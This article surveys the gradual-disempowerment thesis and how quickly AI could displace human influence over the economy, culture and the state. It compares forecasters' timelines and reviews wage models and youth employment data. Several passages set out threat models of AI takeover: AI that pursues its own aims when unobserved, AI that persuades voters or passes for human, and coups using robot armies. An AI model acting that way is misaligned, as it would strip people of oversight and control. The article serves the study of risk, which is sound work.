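# How fast gradual disempowerment could unfold in the economy, culture and the state

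## The gradual-disempowerment thesis and its three systems

Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose influence over society's main systems because artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them step by step, without a coordinated seizure of power. The name comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), that July.

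Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their civilisation as AI improves bit by bit, because firms, governments and audiences keep choosing machines that do a job better than the person who did it before. The paper follows this process through the economy, culture and the state. Its scenario involves neither of the dangers that most writing on catastrophic AI risk deals with, which are deliberate misuse, such as building a biological weapon, and a sudden bid for control by an AI system with its own aims.

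In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a machine to do what its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies, and call a market or a government aligned to the extent that it rewards and produces what people want.

1. People live among large societal systems, such as governments and markets, which human action shapes and which shape people's future in turn. These systems are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
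2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, people lose some of their ability to steer, and the systems lose their built-in reason to serve people. Outcomes may then drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
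5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they cannot even keep themselves alive.

Competition explains why people would go along with this. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, used surgery as an example in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. Once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate looks reckless, even if everyone there likes human surgeons. Duvenaud cited clickbait as a bad incentive that already exists. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos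 loses audience. Giving every producer a loyal AI assistant would not change that incentive.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control means people deliberately steer a system, for example by voting, regulating or boycotting. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve people because it needs them, whether or not anyone steers it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because "we have never seen its absence".

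In the economy, a shopper who boycotts a clothing brand exercises explicit control. People also influence what firms produce by spending their wages, without intending to. A firm that needs staff has to pay them, the staff spend their pay on food and housing, and other firms make money by supplying both. If AI does the work, the pay stops, and firms lose much of their commercial reason to produce for the people who used to earn it. Boycotts also weaken, because people with no income have no spending to withhold.

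Economists usually reply that there is always more useful work to do, and therefore always some wage at which hiring a person is profitable. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but argues that hiring has drawbacks besides the wage. Few firms would want a twelve-year-old's labour at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, and he expects automated firms to see people in much the same way, as unreliable and a liability in any important task.

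Culture has depended on people to believe ideas, repeat them and teach them to their children, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that cultural evolution has so far stayed within the range of cultures in which people remain economically productive, and therefore alive. People also control culture explicitly, as when a school decides what to teach or a listener switches off the radio.

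Duvenaud thinks that wealth and a shared global culture have already weakened the old check on harmful ideas. AI could weaken it further by producing ideas and norms that spread between machines without going through people. People who spend much of their day talking to machines would also pick up ideas from them.

Citizens control the state explicitly by voting. The state is also implicitly aligned with them because it needs their taxes and their service as soldiers. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and healthy, and one with a human army has to consider that soldiers may refuse an order. Duvenaud mostly credits this need for the decent treatment of Western citizens over the last 200 or 300 years. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. Someone who declares himself president on the radio must still persuade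 many commanders and soldiers to follow him, whereas with a robot army he would need only administrator access.

Leaders who can tax AI profits would also have little financial reason to care about citizens without jobs, and Duvenaud thinks they would have some reason to fear those citizens. If government payments were people's only income, they could get ahead only by campaigning for larger payments. Politics would then become so unstable that governments that shut their citizens out of politics would have an advantage.

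The thesis depends on the claim that states treated people well largely because they needed them. The history of democracies cannot settle whether this is true, since every democracy so far has needed its citizens. Habit, law and conviction may explain more of that good treatment than the thesis assumes, and they may persist even after states stop needing people.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

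In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but lose their share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently damage civilisation, counts humanity as disempowered if it has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, even if it is numerous and prosperous.

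The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is harder to defend than the step before it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, put it to Duvenaud that if people own the machines, they receive the profits and should be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that such ownership would be fragile. The owners would hold title to an economy perhaps hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, while contributing nothing to it and barely understanding it. They would keep their wealth only as long as others chose to respect their property. Duvenaud also admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small rent forever.

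### Four events that can each have a date

The question of how fast disempowerment could happen has no single answer, because four different events each have a date of their own:

- Reliance on AI rises: a system would fail or suffer without its AI.
- Dependence on humans falls: the system needs less human work, thought, consent or participation to keep running.
- Outcomes get worse for people.
- The point of no return passes: people can no longer realistically regain influence.

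Rising reliance on AI is the easiest of these to observe, but it proves little about dependence on humans. A benefits office might use an AI system to draft every decision, so that no decisions go out when the system is down for a day. If staff still ring applicants about missing papers, catch the system's mistakes and sign the letters, a strike would also stop the office. The AI handles 100 per cent of the files, but that figure doesn't show how many staff the office could do without. A better test is what happens when some of them leave and nobody replaces them.

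People can lose influence even while they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work expresses values that people alone would not have put into it. If such teams outcompete people who work without AI, important economic and cultural work may move away from human values. Employment figures would not show this shift, because people would still be paid for the work.

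Outcomes don't have to worsen as soon as the three systems depend less on people. Duvenaud expects the short run to look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. People might then live comfortably for a long time, already disempowered, while the machine economy grows around them. In his account, the frightening phase begins when that economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, runs short and people have to compete with machines for it. He adds that people might lose the competition for political power sooner. If he is right, the point of no return could pass while living standards are still rising.

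*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two quantities to separate lost influence from permanently lost influence. $H_{\text{agency}}$ describes how much effective influence people have in a given state of the world, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). A low $Q_{\text{agency}}$ means a high estimated probability, under the conditions in question, that the loss of influence is permanent. A society could therefore have a low $H_{\text{agency}}$ and still recover. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of ever restoring it. The notation is shorthand and comes with no measurements. Any score would also involve a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

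People can lose the means of recovery through disuse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes hypothetical governments around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Institutions treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People keep their voting rights but lose the ability to make such decisions, and with it the ability to contest the ones AI makes. The paper makes a causal argument but doesn't estimate how long each stage would take.

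The last stage could also be abrupt. Duvenaud guesses that people's hold on the state will weaken for a while, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and that a coup or some unfamiliar kind of cartel government will then finish the process quickly. After years of slow change, the point of no return could then fall within a single week.

### A thesis without a timetable

Kulveit and colleagues do not say how long gradual disempowerment would take. Their argument might need culture and the state to change over generations, or it might work just as well if both can change as fast as jobs disappear. Their only hint about speed is that societal systems can change radically "in a matter of years", as in seizures of property, the loss of human rights and the rise of ideologies that drove people to genocide. These examples show that such systems do not always change slowly. But, as Kulveit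 and colleagues stress, they all happened in societies that still ran on human labour. They are evidence that a state can turn on its people quickly, but they don't show how quickly it could stop depending on their labour.

In an online discussion of the paper, Duvenaud summed up most of its argument. If machines keep people out of work for a sustained period, and nobody finds much better ways to align AI or to cooperate, civilisation will serve people less and less well, and they will struggle to stop it. He accepted that faster change would be a good objection to the scenario's plausibility. The argument therefore depends on the period lasting, although he didn't say how many years. Speed also affects whether the process counts as gradual disempowerment at all. The slower the change, he remarked, the harder it is to tell a selfish grab for power from an organisation's ordinary effort to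 grow and keep up with its rivals.

The speed of disempowerment also affects whether people could stop it. Duvenaud describes a race in which human influence declines while society's ability to coordinate improves, partly with AI's help. If coordination improves soon enough, people can still help set the terms. He grants that AI advisers truly loyal to their users might be enough protection, and says the crux for him is whether collective problems such as arms races get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. More time helps only if these problems don't get harder.

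Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole scenario on sociological grounds. He argues that in the scenario every feedback loop reinforces the danger and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects organised resistance and serious conflict, with AI spreading at different speeds under different regimes, so the process could branch or reverse.

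Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion. This amounts to predicting that the opposition will lose, and how plausible that is depends heavily on timing. If, for illustration, most jobs disappeared within ten years but the state went on needing its citizens for another forty, voters would have four decades of real leverage to tax the machines and share out the proceeds. If armies, tax systems and public opinion could change as fast as payrolls, voters would have almost no leverage.

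## How long supporters and critics expect the process to take

A few writers have estimated how long gradual disempowerment would take, and their estimates range from zero years to many decades. Much of the variation arises because they are estimating different things. Some estimate when the process would become irreversible, others when humans would go extinct, and one critic estimates when the public might accept human extinction.

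Kulveit and colleagues give no figure for how long disempowerment would take. Their conclusion describes many small shifts that add up, which suggests a slower process than the abrupt political changes they mention as precedents. They cite two authors who discuss timing directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2002 that an end of this kind might take a relatively long time to arrive. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gives calendar years.

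### Losing control and dying out

Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, starts from the arrival of AGI, which he thought 80 per cent likely before the end of 2029. He saw a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die as a result. He added a separate 50 per cent chance that humanity would survive that stage but then gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. He later raised the 40 points to 44 without changing the dates.

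Critch distinguishes industries that supply what machines need (mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight) from those that serve people (health care, farming, education and entertainment). He expects AI to automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and the industries that serve people to shrink away. Pollution, exhausted resources or war would then kill whoever was left. The years he gives are his personal judgement, not the output of a model. He does not think gradual disempowerment is the quickest route to extinction. If everyone were dead by 2035, he thinks a sudden loss of control would be the more likely cause.

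David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as Davidad, also gives separate timelines for loss of control and extinction. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, through economic competition or "psychological parasitism", but human extinction only in ten to twenty. He attributes the gap to the difficulty of robotics. AI can outcompete an office worker, or get a hold on someone's mind, through a screen, but an economy without people also needs machines that dig, build and repair. Mowshowitz was writing in early 2025, so Dalrymple's estimates put the loss of control between about 2026 and 2030 and extinction between about 2035 and 2045.

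Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought gradual disempowerment could happen over perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz adds that the point of no return could easily come sooner. For the time between that point and disempowerment itself, he borrows the poker term "drawing dead", which describes a player who can't win with any card still to come, although the hand is not over. He considers the process gradual only compared with scenarios in which AI takes over abruptly.

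He allows that the point may already have passed. With the Chinese company DeepSeek's r1 model available for anyone to download, he wrote, humanity might no longer have any way out that it is "plausibly willing to take".

That is a much weaker condition than having no way out. Governments in early 2025 could still have restricted AI, and Mowshowitz doubted only that they would want to. If unwillingness counts, a society can pass the point of no return while every means of recovery still works, and a change of political mood could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test, which requires that realistic means of restoring influence be permanently gone. It also notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. By that test, releasing one model would hardly have been enough.

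Humanity's loss of control may not happen at a single moment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as a build-up of local delegations, many of them sensible when people make them. A company's board can notice when it has lost control of the business, but humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives, so nobody is in a position to record the date. Mowshowitz also thinks the point of no return is probably at least partly a continuum.

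### How long people would take to accept the worst outcome

Tom Davidson gives the longest of these estimates, "many decades", for a narrow event. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he tried to build the most convincing version of a thesis he doubts.

His version has about twenty leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models, and several rival blocs of countries. The AI pursues its own aims when it can get away with it, but it doesn't seek power. Anyone who refuses to use it falls behind, so people adopt beliefs that excuse using it, such as that AI has a right to its own projects, that it is a worthy successor to humanity, or that nothing twenty years away matters. They also come to prefer AI that doesn't warn them. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them less than 1 per cent of the value and diverts the rest to its own ends.

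Davidson doesn't date this point, when everyone is still alive, though he assumes elsewhere in his notes that the process plays out over years. He mentions "many decades" only when he asks whether everyone could die. He thinks people would see that coming and try hard to stop it, so it might take many decades of cultural evolution and growing competition before countries thought their AI was worth the risk. Even then he finds change on that scale unlikely, partly because he expects older generations to stay alive.

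Critch thinks far fewer people need to accept the process than Davidson does. In his view, it could run if only 1 to 10 per cent of people tolerate it, provided that it keeps making those people more powerful until machines replace them too. From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, are already willing to see humanity die out for the sake of other goals. One person's impression of his colleagues is poor evidence, but the disagreement with Davidson affects how long the process might take. Decades are plausible if most of the public has to change its mind, because the speed would then depend on cultural change, but culture may hardly need to change if a small and well-placed minority is enough.

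### Political power before land and energy

Duvenaud expects people to lose political power before they have to compete with machines for land or energy, but he gives few dates. He told 80,000 Hours only that the loss of political power might come "on a faster scale".

Competition for resources comes late because the machine economy first has room to grow. Duvenaud pictures a family that has opted out of the economy and lives in luxury on an acre of land. While land and power are plentiful, nobody gains much by moving them. After enough growth, the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of virtual beings, and the government or others in the economy start to regard the family as "criminally decadent".

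The length of the comfortable period before that depends heavily on growth. An economy that grows by a fraction $g$ each year becomes $M$ times as large after

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. Suppose, for illustration, that land or energy runs short when the economy reaches a thousand times its present size, which takes about ten doublings. At 3 per cent growth a year, that takes about 234 years. At 30 per cent it takes 26 years, and an economy that doubled every year would get there in ten. Duvenaud's "long period" could therefore mean several centuries or less than one working life, and he doesn't name a growth rate.

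People could lose political power before the economy grows a thousandfold. Wiblin suggested that Britain would not become autocratic as soon as AI replaced its workers, because culture and people's preferences would hold it back. Duvenaud agreed that support for democracy, and people's ability to object, would more likely weaken over time. He expects serious pressure once perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of people have a huge amount of free time. States can tolerate road blockades today, he argues, because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. His threshold depends on employment rather than a date, and a country could cross it long before AI had automated everything.

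Duvenaud also expects culture to play a part early on. While people's votes or vetoes still matter, there is a strong incentive to build AI that changes voters' minds, or that passes for human and gets votes itself. Persuading people brings little further benefit once their votes no longer count.

Duvenaud doubts that gradual disempowerment will run to completion, because he expects a faster takeover to cut it short. His only dated estimate, which covers both possibilities, is a 70 to 80 per cent chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. This estimate depends on his values as well as on timing, and he would lower it to 5 or 10 per cent if he thought that a future of flourishing competition among other beings was good in itself.

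Duvenaud gave the interview around August 2025, some months before it came out. Among work written in 2026, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is unusually specific. In its scenario, people's economic role shrinks to almost nothing "within decades", and elections continue for some thirty years while losing their substance. Governments keep rushing to rescue sectors that visibly collapse, so they never address the slow decline in people's economic role. The thirty years are part of an imagined future, not an estimate from data. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now, which would be good advice however long the process took.

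All of these estimates also depend on AI continuing to improve. Jedlička identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption shared by gradual scenarios. A long halt in AI development would push back every date still in the future.

### The estimates side by side

| Author | Event dated | Years | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Point of no return | Sooner than 5–10 years, possibly already past | People who hand power to AI beat those who don't |
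| Davidad, quoted by Mowshowitz | Irrecoverable loss of control | 1–5 years from early 2025 | Economic competition, "psychological parasitism" |
| Davidad, quoted by Mowshowitz | Extinction | 10–20 years from early 2025 | Robotics is hard |
| Todd, reported by Mowshowitz | The process as a whole | 5–10 years | Even "gradual" change would be fast |
| Critch | Ceding control to AI | Mostly 2030–2040 | Automated industries can sustain themselves |
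| Critch | Last human deaths | 2040–2050 | Pollution, resource depletion or war |
| *Policy myopia* | Elections lose their substance | About 30 years | Emergencies crowd out slow problems |
| Davidson | Countries accept the risk of everyone dying | Perhaps many decades | Beliefs would have to change radically |
| Duvenaud, to 80,000 Hours | Loss of political power | No figure, but before resources run short | States stop needing people, who have more time to protest |
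| Duvenaud, to 80,000 Hours | Competition for land or energy | No figure, after a possibly long comfortable period | The machine economy must double many times |

The estimates are much closer together when sorted by event. Davidad's window for extinction overlaps with Critch's in the early 2040s. Their dates for losing control differ by some years, but both put it roughly a decade before extinction. Davidson's estimate of many decades doesn't contradict either of them on loss of control, because it is for a different event. Duvenaud's long comfortable period is also compatible with an early loss of control, since people could lose political power in the 2030s and still live well for the rest of the century.

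Some of the disagreement is real, however. Davidad gives one to five years for people to lose effective influence, while *Policy myopia* gives thirty, and both can't be right about the same society. Davidson also disputes the outcome. If AI does what its developers intend, he thinks everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people ending up with nearly all of it, or than misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

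The estimates also start from different moments. Critch uses calendar years, Davidad counted from the day he wrote, and Davidson's decades begin in a world that already has superhuman AI. If such AI were ten years away, Davidson's estimate would shift ten years later, while Critch's and Davidad's would turn out wrong.

The partial agreement between Critch and Davidad is only weak support for their dates, because the few people who have offered numbers follow the same debates and none of them shows a calculation. Waiting may not show whether the dates are right either. Nearly two years after Davidad wrote, the period he gave for losing control has begun, but nobody can say for certain whether control has been lost, because an irrecoverable loss may not look like one at the time. Duvenaud compares people to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as evidence of the farmer's goodwill.

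Deger Turan, who co-wrote the original paper and runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which is meant to turn the thesis into concrete questions that forecasters can answer. Duvenaud sees two difficulties. If people make better decisions with AI's help, that could be a sign of empowerment or an early stage of disempowerment. People or machines with a stake in the result would also manipulate any measure that mattered. For example, if a law reserved a share of national income for humans, human-AI hybrids would have a reason to demand that it count them as human.

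Duvenaud is also testing how far ahead anyone can predict. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT language models, he is training models on text written before a cut-off such as 1930. The researchers can then measure how much probability a model assigns to real headlines from 1940, improve the method, and apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025. The hard part so far has been keeping later knowledge out of the training text. Duvenaud expects history to speed up, which would make the next decade harder to predict than the 1930s even if the method works.

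### Three readings of the thesis

The thesis describes three systems that could stop depending on people, but it doesn't fix the order. At least three readings are possible:

- The economy, culture and the state move together, within a few years of one another.
- The economy moves first, and culture and the state follow after a lag.
- Culture or the state moves first, while most people still have jobs.

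*Policy myopia* holds that the economy, culture and the state change together, through mechanisms that operate "synchronously". This is easier to imagine with AI than with earlier technologies, because the same language model can draft an advertisement, a sermon and a bill. One improvement can therefore reach all three systems in the same month. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that humanity's resilience has historically come from many parts that fail for different reasons. If banks, broadcasters and ministries all ran on a few similar models, they might well fail for the same reasons. But simultaneous adoption shows only that reliance on AI is rising everywhere at once, which doesn't mean that dependence on humans is falling.

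Other writers expect the economic changes to come first. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use, counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It warns that AI will cause unemployment and that states will then raise most of their revenue from AI capital, losing their incentive to look after citizens. It therefore urges legislators to pass the tax before that incentive disappears. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes the same sequence in its *Gradual disempowerment summary*. Once AI does almost all economic work and governments no longer need people for tax, it says, "the fate of democracy might become an open question". Neither work says how long the lag between the economic and political changes would be, although the case for acting early depends on there being one.

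Davidson also gives the economy priority over culture. As long as people have far more money than AI does, he argues, they will remain the main buyers of culture, and producers will have to make what they want. A reply from the paper's side, in the comments on his notes, was that culture has feedback loops of its own and shapes what buyers want. Its example was anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing discussion in the United States and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that people would own the AI that produced culture, and that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence.

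If the reply is right, culture could change before the economy does. Duvenaud's example is OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o in August 2025. So many users had formed intense relationships with the model that the company could not ignore their protests. Nobody had planned this attachment, and it directed resources to an AI system while most people still had jobs. Duvenaud concedes that this was not disempowerment, since people asked for the model and got it.

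Another commenter on Davidson's notes doubts that machines could win people over just by producing more. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AI that makes content and their opponents paid for the rest, both sides might produce about equally engaging work, and people could choose the side they liked better. This argument assumes that engaging content becomes cheap and that people can still find the smaller group's work.

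The state could also automate its offices and army while firms still need workers. Duvenaud says he wouldn't be very scared of a government of machines if people were still indispensable in some important roles. He would be much more afraid of a human government that had no use for anyone. On that view, a state that automated early would become dangerous only once the economy had automated too. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about coups, because whoever controls a robot army can seize power even in a country with full employment.

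If the economy has to stop depending on people first, then culture and the state should still depend on them wherever most people have jobs, and a clear exception would be evidence against this view. The claim that the three systems change together would fail if one of them lost most of its dependence on people while the other two stayed as they were for decades. Evidence that culture or the state changed first would have to show that the system kept running after the people it used to need had left or withdrawn their consent, not just that it used AI heavily.

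## The economy: wage models and job losses since 2022

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the economic part of their thesis with a graph of future wages. In it, wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, then collapse some time before machines can do everything. Simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) inspired the graph.

### Why wages rise before they collapse

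The economists Korinek and Suh divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. Teaching economics, for example, includes preparing slides, grading problem sets and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. They prefer to measure complexity by how much computation a machine needs for the task, which often has little to do with how hard people find it. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost no computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal.

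Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially, much as the power of computer chips has. The economy needs all the tasks, because doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another.

Automation then affects wages in two opposing ways. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the tasks that remain. The economy produces more, which makes an hour of human work more valuable, but the same number of people now crowd into fewer tasks, which makes it less valuable. As long as labour is scarce, the wage is

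$$w = A^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{1/\sigma}(1-\Phi)^{1/\sigma}$$

where $A$ is productivity, $Y$ is output, $L$ is the amount of labour and $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The parameter $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how easily one task can stand in for another. Automation raises $Y/L$ and lowers $1-\Phi$. The first effect is larger early on, so wages rise, but the second eventually overtakes it.

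Labour is scarce only while

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, meaning machines and everything else that can do automated work. Once $\Phi$ passes this limit, the tasks that only people can do no longer occupy everyone, and some people have to work alongside machines on tasks that either could do. They can't earn more than the machine costs. Since all workers in the basic model are alike, everyone's wage falls to that level.

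In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, so the limit is 10/11, or about 91 per cent of tasks. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, start to fall sharply at about 83 per cent, and have lost about 85 per cent of their value by the time automation reaches the limit. The economy still depends on humans at that point, because only they can do the last 9 per cent of tasks, so a strike by all workers would stop it. Any single worker, however, would be easy to replace.

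Investment can delay the collapse or prevent it. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, faster automation raises wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse. These percentages are only illustrative, because the same parameters imply that a fully automated economy grows by 18 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy has ever sustained.

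### Four scenarios and their assumed dates

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, which differ in how complex human tasks can get.

| Scenario | Tasks that people can do | Assumed time to full automation | Wages in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit; the share left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year | Never | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
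| Baseline AGI | Upper limit | 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit, with fewer hard tasks | 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many fall quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Never | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's model assumes the 20 years and the 5 years rather than deriving them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, guessed in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, and Korinek and Suh used the two ends of his range. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary of the scenarios, attributes their differences to the complexity of human tasks and the speed of AI progress. The model calculates what happens to wages given both factors, so Kulveit and colleagues' graph, which also assumes a fixed time to full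 automation, can't be evidence about how long automation will take.

If the five-year scenario had started when Hinton made his guess, wages would have collapsed around the middle of 2026, and they did not. The 20-year scenario is much harder to rule out. Machines can do 61 per cent of tasks at the start of the simulation, and with the initial amount of capital, labour stops being scarce once they can do 82 per cent. A 20-year path that began in 2023 would reach that point around 2034, or somewhat later because of new investment. Wages grow slightly in the early years of this path so, as under business as usual, one would expect no wage collapse by 2026.

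Even slow automation can lower wages if some resource is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh added such a resource, such as minerals, to their model and gave its owners a tenth of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peaked after about 10 years and labour stopped being scarce after about 25. They also found that a society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even after machines could do them. Reserving jobs would be a form of explicit control, and it would have to withstand competition from societies that did not do so.

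The model leaves out adoption delays and unemployment, both of which matter for timing. In it, firms use machines as soon as the machines are capable and worth the cost, with no delay for contracts, training or mistakes. Everyone also has a job at the going wage, so automation can affect pay but not unemployment, whereas real employers can stop hiring long before they cut anyone's salary.

### Young workers in the United States

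The best-known evidence that AI has begun to displace workers concerns this kind of slowdown in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with, then compared how employment in each group had changed, by age, since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

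They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

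This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations became rarer, and base pay barely changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that can be written down and taught in a classroom than knowledge people gain on the job, which would explain why beginners are affected most.

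The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent in June 2026, so it is still growing. It opened by nearly half a percentage point a month up to July 2025 and by a little over a third of a point a month afterwards, which means that there is no sign of acceleration so far. (Their first version, in August 2025, gave a relative decline of 13 per cent, but that came from a different calculation.)

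It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Rising interest rates are the most common rival explanation, since they also discouraged hiring after 2022. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen concluded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms.

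Education is a more serious problem. In the occupation-level comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have fared badly for reasons unrelated to AI. AI may also be the reason, because it is best at graduate jobs, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

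Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and the fall in exposed jobs reduced their number by about 6 per cent. That is less than 0.6 per cent of all jobs at these firms over three and a half years.

### Denmark and Norway

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) examined whether Danish employers and workers who use AI have fared differently from those who don't. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, office clerks and journalists. They matched the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

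Chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and hours, even for people who used them every day, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Lack of interest does not explain this result. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 93 per cent of workers had tried them and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85 per cent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

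Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people, including young people, at much the same rates as those that didn't.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American gap, but it isn't conclusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that comparing adopters with other firms has its own problems, because firms don't adopt AI at random and AI can affect firms that don't use it. For example, a translation agency that avoids AI may lose customers to one that uses it and stop hiring juniors, and the comparison would then count the lost jobs among non-adopters. Employers may also hire less because of what they expect AI to do next year. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most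 people who used AI at work used it as a chatbot, not as an agent that could carry out a long job by itself.

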